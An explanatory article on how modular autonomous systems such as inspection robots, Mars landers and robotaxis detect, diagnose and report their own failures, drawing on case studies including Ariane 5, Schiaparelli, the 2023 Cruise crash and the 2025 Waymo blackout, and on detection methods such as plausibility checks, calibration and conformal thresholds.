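# How modular autonomous systems detect their own failures, report them, and recognise orders they cannot carry out

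## What does it mean for a modular system to monitor itself?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals without step-by-step human control, such as a driverless car, a spacecraft or a software agent that books travel. Most such systems are modular, which means that separate parts handle sensing, planning and action, and each depends on the others' output. Self-monitoring is how such a system detects, while running, that one of its parts has stopped working properly or that it cannot carry out an instruction. Much of the vocabulary comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field that began to standardise its terms in the early 1980s, and an influential way of arranging the parts comes from mobile robotics.

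In *Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to a changing environment. He excludes thermostats because their goals are fixed and their temperature readings need no interpretation. His model of an autonomous agent has modules for perceiving, maintaining a model of the environment, choosing goals, planning and self-adapting. These modules share knowledge that includes the output of monitors that check the agent's own behaviour for failures.

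### An inspection robot and its parts

A wheeled robot that inspects a chemical plant might have four modules. The camera module photographs gauges and detects obstacles, and the localisation module estimates where the robot is. The planner turns instructions into routes, and the motor controller turns routes into wheel speeds. A remote operator in a control room sends the instructions and reads what the robot sends back. Real robots have a similar structure. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a remote-inspection robot whose navigation part receives an estimated position from the localisation part and a command to move somewhere from a decision-making agent.

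A **module**, or component, is a part of the system with its own task and a defined interface to the other parts. A contract can make that task precise by stating what the module assumes and what it guarantees in return. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write such contracts in first-order logic in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*. For the example robot, the localisation module might assume ten laser scans a second and guarantee an estimate within 20 centimetres of the true position. The robot doesn't know its true position, so any check of this guarantee during operation has to use a stand-in, such as whether the laser scans match the map at the estimated position.

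A **directive** is an instruction that a module or the whole system must carry out, including any deadline and limits. "Photograph gauge 7 within fifteen minutes and stay out of the flooded bay" is a directive to the robot. The robot's planner then issues smaller directives to the motor controller.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of faults and failures. A **fault** is a defect or disturbance, inside or outside a module, that can make the module go wrong. An **error** is a wrong internal state, which may or may not cause a failure. A **failure** occurs when the module does not deliver the service it should. Suppose the sensor that counts a robot's wheel rotations has worked loose. The fault is dormant while the robot stands still. Once the robot drives off, the count goes wrong, and so does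 the position stored in the localisation module. If a laser scan corrects that position before anything uses it, no failure occurs. If the wrong position reaches the planner, the localisation module has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the planner. The planner's code has no defect, but it computes a wrong route because it was given the wrong starting point.

A system can fail in timing as well as content, so a correct position that arrives two seconds late is also a failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. People can therefore recognise a failure afterwards in behaviour that met every written requirement. This limits all automatic checking, because a program can only compare behaviour with what somebody wrote down or otherwise built into it.

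A **silent failure** produces no report and no obvious sign. If the camera lens fogs over and the module keeps sending "no obstacle" in the usual format, nothing looks wrong downstream. (The dependability literature uses the term more narrowly. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a failure that produces no output at all, and call wrong output without a warning an "unsignaled failure".) Sometimes no single part is at fault. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing applications made of several AI agents, describes a travel booking in which the accommodation and transport records are each valid but together exceed the budget. To find the problem, a check has to compare both records with the user's request, so it can't run until both exist.

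A **monitor** is a mechanism that checks, while the system is running, whether a module is doing what it should. A **failure report** is a message from a module or monitor to other parts of the system, or to a person, that something has failed or cannot be done. The inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) handles a low battery in a similar way. A battery monitor sends the charge level to an interface module, which alerts the module that chooses goals when the rover must recharge. That module then stops sending the rover to the next hot spot on its map.

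Some systems also treat the absence of a failure report as a sign of success. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes FT-SR, a programming language in which a module automatically notifies other modules when a failure has used up its spare capacity. If they receive no notification, the other modules can to some extent assume that their commands succeeded. But a monitor can raise a false alarm (a report of a failure that did not happen) or make a missed detection (a failure that goes unreported). Under this convention, a missed detection leads other modules to assume that their commands succeeded when they may not have.

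### Three layers, and controllers that detect their own failures

Until about 1985, most researchers built robots on a "sense, plan, act" scheme, in which information flowed one way from sensors through a world model and a plan to the motors. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes two problems with this scheme. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And if one step turned out unexpectedly, the robot carried on with later steps that no longer fitted, so a researcher had to run after it and press the emergency stop. The rival approach kept almost no internal record and reacted directly to sensor readings. It was fast, but a robot with no memory of a wall would drive into it when the sonar pulse bounced off at an angle and the sensor stopped detecting the wall.

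At least three groups arrived at much the same compromise at about the same time. The **three-layer architecture** sorts a robot's algorithms by what they need to remember or predict:

- The *controller* runs tight feedback loops between sensors and motors, such as following a wall. It keeps little or no memory, and each cycle must finish within a short, fixed time.
- The *sequencer* selects which of these behaviours should run next. It keeps a record of the past but does no searching ahead.
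- The *deliberator* does the slow work that involves predicting the future, above all planning. The robot may change behaviour several times before the deliberator has an answer.

In the inspection robot, the motor controller is the bottom layer, and the planner module houses both the sequencer and the deliberator.

Gat's rule is that designers should build the controllers in the bottom layer to "fail cognizantly". Gat assumes that no algorithm on a real robot can avoid failure entirely, and so proposes algorithms that "never fail to detect a failure". A **cognizant failure** is a module's failure to do its job that the module itself detects, so that other parts can correct it.

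This helps because the layers hold different information. If a pallet blocks the corridor, a motor controller designed only to keep going will push, slip and push again, while the sequencer still has the move recorded as in progress. A controller that checks its own progress against conditions for success, failure and abort will end the attempt and report the failure. The sequencer has a record of earlier attempts, so it can try the other side of the corridor or give up on it. The deliberator has the map and can search for another route. The controller can do neither, since it holds no history and has no time to search, but the two upper layers can respond only if it reports that the current behaviour is not working.

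Gat's example is Alfred, which competed in a 1993 robot contest. Alfred followed walls with a sideways-facing sonar, which sometimes lost the wall. Its controller rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance, steered by the heading it had held at the last valid reading, and stopped if it travelled more than two metres without another. This differs slightly from detecting a failure, because the controller could detect only that it had gone too long without evidence of a wall, not whether it had actually lost the wall. When an obstacle lay straight ahead, Alfred's control layer had no basis for choosing left or right, so it left the choice to sequencing code, which swung the robot one way and then the other at growing angles until a path opened.

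Alfred came second in one event and was the only robot to complete the other, using contest code that one person wrote in three days. These results are decent evidence that the arrangement is practical, but weak evidence that a controller can meet the rule of never missing a failure. Gat gives no count of failures caught and missed, and failure detection on a real robot relies on the same unreliable sensors as everything else. The rule makes more sense as a priority, because a failure that the controller misses may deprive every layer above it of the chance to recover. Recovery also cannot always wait for the upper layers. After a collision, Alfred's drive mechanism was under mechanical stress, so the controller itself backed the robot away at once, although Gat would have preferred to put that response in the sequencer.

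Designers still separate the layers. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for inspecting residential property. AI agents run at the upper level, and a robot controller below them accepts motion commands and returns information about its state. This separation also stops the agents from sending unvalidated commands directly to the actuators.

### Four judgements that are easy to confuse

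"Something is wrong" can mean at least four things, and each rests on a different comparison.

| Judgement | In the inspection robot | What the system compares |
|---|---|---|
| "I have failed" | The localisation module's estimate no longer fits its laser scans | A module's output with that module's own task |
| "Another module has failed" | The planner receives positions that jump four metres between updates | A neighbour's output with what the neighbour should deliver |
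| "This directive cannot be achieved" | Gauge 7 is in a room whose door may swing shut, and the operator has ruled out any risk of trapping the robot | The directive with every available course of action |
| "This directive cannot be achieved in time" | The route takes 20 minutes and the deadline is in 15 | The shortest expected duration with the time left |

A module's own failure can be confused with another module's because failures spread. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports tests on automated shuttles in which researchers induced failures in one subsystem at a time. A sensor failure set off several diagnoses across the vehicle. An affected module may be unable to tell bad input from a defect of its own. The framework resolves this by giving the diagnosis modules the same dependencies as the components they monitor. If localisation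 and the sensor both look faulty, and localisation depends on the sensor, the sensor is the more likely cause. This let the system identify the directly affected component in these tests, but they included too few failures to show reliably how often it would succeed on the road.

An **unachievable directive** is one that no available course of action can satisfy, given present capabilities, time and constraints. It needs no failure anywhere. Sifakis gives a way of seeing why. Treat the world as a set of states, linked by actions that the agent controls and actions that it does not. To reach a target state while avoiding a bad one, the agent needs a set of states *W* that meets four conditions:

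1. *W* contains the present state.
2. *W* does not contain the bad state.
3. Every uncontrollable action that starts in *W* also ends in *W*.
4. The agent, by choosing its own actions well, can reach the target without leaving *W*.

For gauge 7, the target is "inside the room, photograph taken", and the bad state is "inside the room, door shut". To reach the target, *W* must include "inside the room, door open". But the door may close by itself, and that uncontrollable action leads straight to the bad state, so conditions 2 and 3 cannot both hold and no plan exists. The camera, localisation module, planner and motors are all working, so a check of their health would not reveal the problem. An algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for small, finite models, but Sifakis notes that theory offers no guarantee that one exists for infinite or complex environments.

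To achieve a directive with a deadline, the robot must also be able to finish in time. If the route to a gauge is 600 metres long and the robot drives at 1 metre per second, the trip takes 10 minutes, which meets a 15-minute deadline. If an overheating motor halves the robot's speed, the trip takes 20 minutes, so the robot can still reach the gauge but not by the deadline. A failed module does not make every directive unachievable, since a robot with a dead camera may still be able to return to its dock.

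The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More time helps the slow robot but not the one facing the unreliable door, which needs someone to wedge it open. A failed sensor needs a technician or a fallback to some simpler way of operating. If a robot reports only "task failed", the operator has to guess which remedy applies. Alfred did not need these distinctions in one contest event, where it had to leave a room by a door that might be in any of three places and that opened at some point between one and three minutes after the start. It tried each place in turn and moved on when a time limit ran out. The timer could have expired because Alfred was at the wrong place, had reached the right place too early, or was blocked by furniture, but the response was the same in every case.

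### What engineers mean by self-awareness

Engineers sometimes call a system that can make such judgements "self-aware". Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, two of the computer scientists behind the contracts described above, explain the term in practical terms through two questions a system should be able to answer about itself: how well is it functioning, and what can it currently do? Monitors provide the answer to the first. The second concerns **capabilities**, the actions the system can perform, described by the conditions they need and the results they should produce. The inspection robot has the capability "can photograph a gauge" only while the camera works and the light is good enough.

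A modular system that monitors itself has to track what it can currently do, because a list of capabilities drawn up at the factory goes out of date when the first part breaks. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020), a paper on design principles for autonomous systems, recommends that information about which sensors and actuators are available be accessible to many components rather than built into the code for one mission. It also recommends that the system confirm that its sensors and actuators work before it needs them. A robot that tests its camera at the dock can report a fault before it accepts a directive to take photographs.

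None of this implies anything about consciousness. Robohub's *robot know thyself* says that nobody has any idea how to build a sentient machine, but that lower levels of self-awareness may be very useful and are more achievable in the near term. The "I" in "I have failed" is shorthand. In a running robot, the report may be just a message containing the sending module's identifier and a status code.

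## Why does it matter that a system knows and says that it has failed?

Other modules keep using a failed module's output until a report makes them stop, so even a bare status code can protect the rest of a system. But whatever receives the report has to recognise it and have a better option than continuing as before. In four well-documented incidents between 1996 and 2025, part of the system registered that something was wrong, but a rocket still broke up, a Mars lander crashed, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) dragged an injured pedestrian, and a fleet of robotaxis blocked city streets. Much of the harm came from how the software, or the people responsible for it, responded to the warning.

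### Ariane 5: a failure report treated as flight data

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry board, traced the loss to a calculation that the rocket did not need.

The Ariane 5 rocket measured its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent the rocket's orientation and velocity to the main computer, which used them to swivel the engine nozzles. A second unit with identical hardware and software ran as a spare, and the main computer could switch to it if the active one failed.

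Both units ran a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. On the older Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight, as a side effect of a feature for restarting an interrupted countdown. Engineers kept it on Ariane 5 for commonality, although it did nothing useful after lift-off. One of its values, related to horizontal velocity, had to fit into a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit.

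Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They left the horizontal value unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. Nobody tested the units on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, a test that would have exposed the mistake before launch.

The spare unit's computer detected the error 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. After any software exception (an error that interrupts normal execution), the specification required the unit to signal a failure on the data line, store the details in memory and shut down its processor. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit hit the same error and did the same. It then sent diagnostic data, some of which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer could not switch to the spare, which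 had already shut down. From the false readings, it calculated a large deviation that had never happened and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

Both units detected the error and followed their instructions for reporting it. The error occurred in a routine that no longer mattered, and Lions describes both units as still healthy when they switched themselves off. They could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. The shutdown rule turned a harmless error into a failure because its designers had written it with random hardware failures in mind. If a chip breaks in one unit, it is sensible to shut that unit down and use the other, but a design error in shared software disables both.

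The stored details were no use to the rocket, but investigators later recovered both units near the launch site and read from them exactly what had gone wrong.

The inquiry recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best-effort data. That would probably have saved this flight, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because best-effort data can be badly wrong and the receiving module then needs a way to handle it. Twenty years later, a Mars lander crashed even though its motion sensor never stopped sending data.

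### Schiaparelli: an impossible altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to demonstrate a landing on Mars ahead of a later mission. The lander entered the Martian atmosphere on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the published version of ESA's inquiry report, describes a chain of events that began when the parachute opened.

The lander swung under the parachute faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor correctly raised a saturation flag, which meant that the true rotation rate was above its limit. While the flag was up, the guidance software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at that limit, so the estimated angle kept growing. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, and its movements largely cancelled out. By the time the flag dropped, the estimated orientation was wrong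 by about 165 degrees, or almost upside down.

Engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted longer, and nobody had measured its duration when they accepted the sensor from its supplier. Preflight simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees a second, but the designers didn't treat saturation as a danger.

About a minute after the parachute opened, the lander switched on its radar, which worked properly. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software converted this into altitude:

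altitude = distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

The software had calculated that the lander was deep underground, because the cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative. In a simplified case, with the radar pointing straight down from 4 kilometres, an error of 165 degrees gives an altitude of 4 × cos 165°, or about −3.9 kilometres.

A monitor did detect a problem when the radar's measurements failed a comparison with the motion sensor's for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, as intended, because its designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. They had also assumed that any disagreement would come from a faulty radar, so the software had no check on the orientation estimate, which was the part that was wrong.

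Since the calculated altitude was below the limit for dropping the parachute, the software released it. Two seconds later it fired the thrusters. The rule for switching them off depended on the lander's total energy, which per kilogram is

*E = gh + v²/2*

where *g* is gravity, *h* altitude and *v* speed. With Martian gravity of about 3.7 m/s² and an altitude of −3.7 kilometres, say, the first term is about −13,700 joules per kilogram. The lander would have had to be falling at more than 165 metres a second for the total to rise above zero. The condition for switching off was therefore true at once, and the thrusters stopped after 3 seconds. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have burned for 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground 34 seconds later at roughly 150 metres a second.

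The sensor's warning was correct and reached the right module, but the way that module handled it caused the damage. There was also good evidence on board that the estimated orientation was wrong, because a lander pointing its radar at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several simple checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second.

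Those checks would have caught the error, but after rejecting its only altitude estimate the lander would still have had to land, and the designers had prepared no recovery strategy for that. The inquiry board believed that the lander could have used its radar to work out its orientation again on two axes, and that a safe landing might still have been possible. This is plausible, though nobody can now show that such a landing would have worked.

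### The Cruise crash: a wrong diagnosis and a harmful fallback

A **fallback** is the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when it cannot continue normal operation. In automated driving, it usually aims for a **minimal risk condition**, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the car cannot complete its trip. Cars commonly reach this state by pulling over to the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over in this way while a woman was trapped underneath it.

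A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, braked too late to avoid her. Cruise (2024) later filed two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged their timelines into one.

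| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
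| 5.8 | A monitor registers a mismatch in wheel rotation and triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact had occurred, which it determined from where the car's sensors had last tracked the object. By then the sensors were tracking the woman only intermittently, and just before the impact the laser sensors used to locate her could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it. It therefore classed the crash as a side impact and selected a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. The software therefore did not accept the car's position as a place to stop, and moved the car forward.

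Exponent found no malfunctioning hardware or software that could have contributed to the crash, so a monitor looking only for broken parts would have had nothing to report. This resembles the earlier example of gauge 7, where every module worked but the directive was still impossible. The collision detector registered the crash but misdiagnosed it, and the fallback was designed for a different kind of crash.

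The monitor that ended the dragging compared the rotation of the car's wheels and triggered a stop when one turned differently from the others. Without it, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. This is one of the few places in the four cases where self-monitoring had a visible benefit. The check reduced the harm even though it had nothing to do with pedestrians and did not identify the cause.

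Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before moving again. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, which gave nobody time to look. Moving was much more dangerous than waiting because the car had just hit something and then lost track of it, although a car stopped in a traffic lane can also cause a crash. Even Exponent, writing for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

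The reporting went wrong among people too. Interview notes in Cruise's filing record that one remote operator saw the woman on the car's hood and heard the bumps, and that another saw the car pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote team, who were contractors, knew of the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night, but it could not interview those operators. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer who had worked out from vehicle data that the dragging had happened sent the first message about it to reach staff across the company.

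Cruise then met state and federal regulators. Its staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not mention it because they had decided to rely on the video to show what happened. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Meanwhile the company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior staff now knew otherwise. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. As with the diagnostic data on Ariane 5, the information was sent, but the recipients had to work out what it meant.

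### Waymo: too many requests for help at once

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the affected junctions, and others stopped in the middle of them, so human drivers had to swerve around the taxis.

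Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, explains that a car may also ask for confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. The company suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. Normal service resumed by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

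No part of any car had to fail for this to happen. Each request could be perfectly reasonable, since asking for help with an uncertain decision is what a designer would want a car to do. The trouble lay in the number of requests and the capacity to answer them. Suppose that 20 people handle requests and each request takes half a minute. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 requests are waiting. A car that asks at that point waits 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, because Waymo gave no figures for staff, requests or waiting times.)

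Small outages can give a misleading impression of how well a system for sending cars' requests to staff works. Waymo says that its procedure, introduced during early deployment, had been effective in small outages. Waits stay short as long as requests arrive more slowly than staff can answer them, but once that limit is passed, they keep growing until the requests slow down. A machine can sometimes detect its own overload, as Apollo 11's guidance computer did during the 1969 Moon landing, but a stalled car cannot shorten the queue ahead of it.

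Stalled cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff might have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the help system treats every car separately.

Waymo's help desk shares a weakness with Ariane 5's spare unit, because both backups are weakest when a problem affects everything at once. A spare unit is good protection against failures that strike one unit at a time, but Ariane's units ran the same software and met the same unexpected value. Waymo's help desk was well suited to problems that arose at different times in different places, but the power cut affected cars running similar software at the same time.

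Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks when junctions are unusually hard to read, with police directing traffic and drivers unsure whose turn it is. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the staff would have corrected the car's choice, and Waymo hasn't published that number.

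### The limits of accident reports as evidence

We can't judge how well self-monitoring works from accident reports like these, because nobody opens an inquiry when a sensor fails, the spare takes over and the flight continues. Suppose a type of system has four accidents because its monitors missed a failure or the system mishandled the warning. The monitoring dealt successfully with 60 per cent of failures if there were 10 in all, but with 99.96 per cent if there were 10,000. The accident reports would be identical in both cases because they don't include the total number of failures.

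Lions notes that design reviews in a programme of Ariane 5's size successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures. People carry out these reviews before launch, but like successful monitoring in flight, they leave few traces outside the programme when they succeed. A record of successful missions can also hide a bad failure response for years. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's saturation flag had lasted the expected 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have landed safely, and its other design weaknesses would probably never have been found. Ariane 4 had likewise flown without trouble using the same type of unit as Ariane 5, because its trajectory kept the value within range.

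The four accounts also differ in reliability. The Ariane inquiry was independent of the project, and simulations using the real trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events, so there is little doubt about the cause. Cruise paid for both of its investigations. Neither covered the company's wider safety processes, the published technical analysis has passages blacked out, and Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. Waymo's post is the company's own account of its difficulties, written within days of them.

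Claims about what would have happened otherwise are even less certain. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid the woman even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, working from the same crash data and Exponent's own stopping calculations, says the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Since experts can disagree about whether prompt braking would have prevented one collision, estimates of how many accidents a better monitor would prevent deserve even more caution.

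A single well-investigated accident can establish that a particular chain of events is possible. Flight 501 showed that a spare running identical software does not protect against errors in that software. To find out how often such chains occur, and how often a monitor stops them, someone has to count the uneventful cases as well, either by causing failures on purpose, as researchers did with the automated shuttles, or by recording every alarm and what came of it.

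## How can a component detect its own failure?

A module detects its own failure by comparing a measurement with what its designers worked out in advance or what it learned from earlier runs. The simplest checks use knowledge that fits into one line of code, such as a robot's top speed. The hardest need a neural network trained on hundreds of past attempts, because the module being checked can fail even when nothing inside it is broken.

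### Checks on parts and signals

A **built-in self-test** gives a module a small task with a known answer. The inspection robot's computer can add up the bytes of its stored program and compare the total with a number recorded at the factory. Its camera module can photograph a printed card at the dock and compare the photo with a stored picture. Such a test covers only the part it exercises, and only at the moment it runs. A motor that spins freely on the dock may still stall under load, and a loose cable may stay connected during the test but disconnect at the first bump.

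*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the coverage problem from the development of a simulation for testing robot-failure monitors. The simulation had to restore saved moments of a robot's run exactly. Replays of 3,000 saved moments reproduced the recorded joint movements with no deviation, but this check missed a mismatch in the sensor data that the robot's controller received in some runs. A stricter test, with the random disturbances switched off so that the right outcome was known, exposed the mismatch.

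A *range check* rejects values that can't be right, such as a battery at 130 per cent or Schiaparelli's negative altitude. A *plausibility check* compares a value with other things the module has measured. If the robot's top speed is *v*, the time between position estimates is *Δt* and each estimate may be wrong by up to *e*, then two successive estimates should satisfy

|new position − old position| ≤ *v* × *Δt* + 2*e*

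At 1 metre per second, with ten position estimates a second and a permitted error of 20 centimetres in each, consecutive estimates can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 metres. A jump of four metres fails this check at once. But an error that grows by one centimetre per estimate passes every time, and after a minute the position is six metres out.

Timing is about as easy to check as range. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system keep a "self model", a description of its parts and how each should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. It might then notify the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors.

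The sensor's own software could run the same check by counting the messages it sent in the past second and raising an alarm if the count falls below 15. If the rate drops from 20 to 10 messages per second, the count after *t* seconds is 20 − 10*t*, so the alarm comes after half a second. With a four-second window and a limit of 60, the alarm takes two seconds, but a brief disruption is less likely to trigger it.

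Fisher and colleagues point out that it is often harder to detect a sensor that reports at the right rate but sends wrong data, perhaps because it has lost its calibration. They suggest that the self model also describe the expected form of the data. This helps if the error changes that form, as when a reading freezes at one value. It would not catch a thermometer that reads two degrees too high, because the data would still have the expected form.

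### Did the action work?

A module that sends a command to a motor can check whether the expected result follows. *Expecting the Unexpected* says that an autonomous system should notice when an action has not produced the desired result, unlike a fly that keeps flying at a window pane. Its example is an MIT robot that fell at a 2015 contest while stepping out of a vehicle that was still moving. The robot might have avoided the fall if it had sensed that it was still rolling forward or starting to shake.

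Dennis and Fisher's way of describing a capability makes this kind of check systematic. Besides what an action needs and should produce (its preconditions and postconditions), it lists separate conditions for deciding that an attempt has succeeded, has failed or should be aborted. For the inspection robot, "drive to the inspection point" might look like this:

| Part of the description | Example |
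|---|---|
| Preconditions | Position known to within 20 cm, battery above 30 per cent, all drive motors respond |
| Postcondition | The robot is standing within 30 cm of the point |
| Success condition | The estimated position is within 30 cm of the point and the wheels have stopped |
| Failure condition | The robot has made less than half the expected progress over 10 seconds |
| Abort condition | A motor is hotter than 90 °C |

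Suppose the point is 60 metres away, the robot should drive at 1 metre per second, and a damaged bearing makes one wheel drag. The preconditions hold, because the motors respond normally when the robot tests them on the dock. Ten seconds into the trip, the robot should have covered 10 metres, but its laser scans show that it has covered only 4. Because this is less than half the expected distance, the controller stops the robot and reports a failure. Without the failure condition, the robot would have kept driving at that speed. The trip would have taken two and a half minutes, and the wheel might have failed on the way.

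Suppose instead that the damage is milder and the robot covers 7 metres in ten seconds. It is slow but still making progress, so the failure condition stays false. However, the motor has to work harder than usual, and after 40 seconds it passes 90 °C. The abort condition then ends an attempt that might have succeeded, because finishing it could burn out the motor. A single "arrived" flag would not have distinguished either trip from a normal one in progress, because it stays false until the robot arrives.

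The limits in such a description are partly guesswork. With a strict progress limit, the controller would report a failure whenever the robot slowed down for a person, and with a loose one it would let the robot keep driving on a bad wheel. The mismatch also doesn't identify its cause. The wheel might be fine and the position estimate wrong, so the controller needs more evidence, such as the extra current that a dragging wheel draws. If the estimated position is three metres off, the robot will stop in the wrong place and report success.

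### Confidence scores and calibration

Many newer robots use a *learned policy*, a neural network trained on demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. If the policy closes the gripper on empty air, the software raises no exception. The network's arithmetic was correct, and the movement may be smooth and within the arm's limits. Researchers therefore look for a number that rises when the policy is likely to be wrong.

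The easiest signal to obtain is the network's own confidence. A network that reads gauges assigns a probability to each possible reading, and its confidence is the highest of those probabilities. Some policies choose each movement as a series of tokens, or discrete codes, each with a probability *p*. A common uncertainty score is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.6 for one with probability 0.2. A monitor can average the scores over the tokens or take the highest.

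**Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated module gives with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent are right. To measure it, engineers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a gauge-reading module gives 600 answers with confidence around 0.95, of which 90 per cent are right, and 400 with confidence around 0.70, of which 55 per cent are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the module is overconfident by nine percentage points. Engineers can rescale the confidence scores to correct this, but the correction holds only for inputs like those they measured.

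Good calibration isn't enough to catch failures. A module that always reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but because its score never changes, it can't help pick out the mistakes. A monitor needs scores that separate failed runs from successful ones. This is usually measured by **ROC-AUC**, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing scores 50.

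Token confidence does badly on robots by this measure. *SAFE* (2025) tests failure detectors on vision-language-action models, general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. On a real robot arm doing tasks new to the detectors, four confidence scores ranged from 46 to 54. This is probably because token probabilities concern the next movement, while success depends on the whole task. In some of the simulated runs, the policy missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement anyway. A network that has learned to place an object after every grasp may assign that movement a high probability even when the grasp has failed.

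### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to measure how far the current situation is from anything in the training data. This is practical because developers already have plenty of successful demonstrations but would struggle to collect examples of every possible failure.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector called FAIL-Detect on this idea. Its best score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation *O* tends to produce noise *Z* further from the centre of the bell than a familiar one does, so the squared length of *Z* serves as the failure score.

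The detector then needs a threshold. A fixed one works poorly, since scores naturally rise and fall during a task, so Xu and colleagues use a method called **conformal prediction** to set one that varies with time:

1. Record the scores from a set of successful runs and split the runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score *μ(t)* at each time and a scale *s(t)* for the normal variation around it.
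3. For each run in the second group, find the largest deviation from the average at any time, measured in units of *s(t)*.
4. Choose *h* so that 95 per cent of these largest deviations fall below it, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds *μ(t)* + *h* × *s(t)*.

Using each run's largest deviation matters because a single false alarm at any time spoils a successful run. If a monitor made 50 independent checks per run, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 92 per cent of successful runs would have at least one. The method limits false alarms to about 5 per cent of successful runs, provided new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

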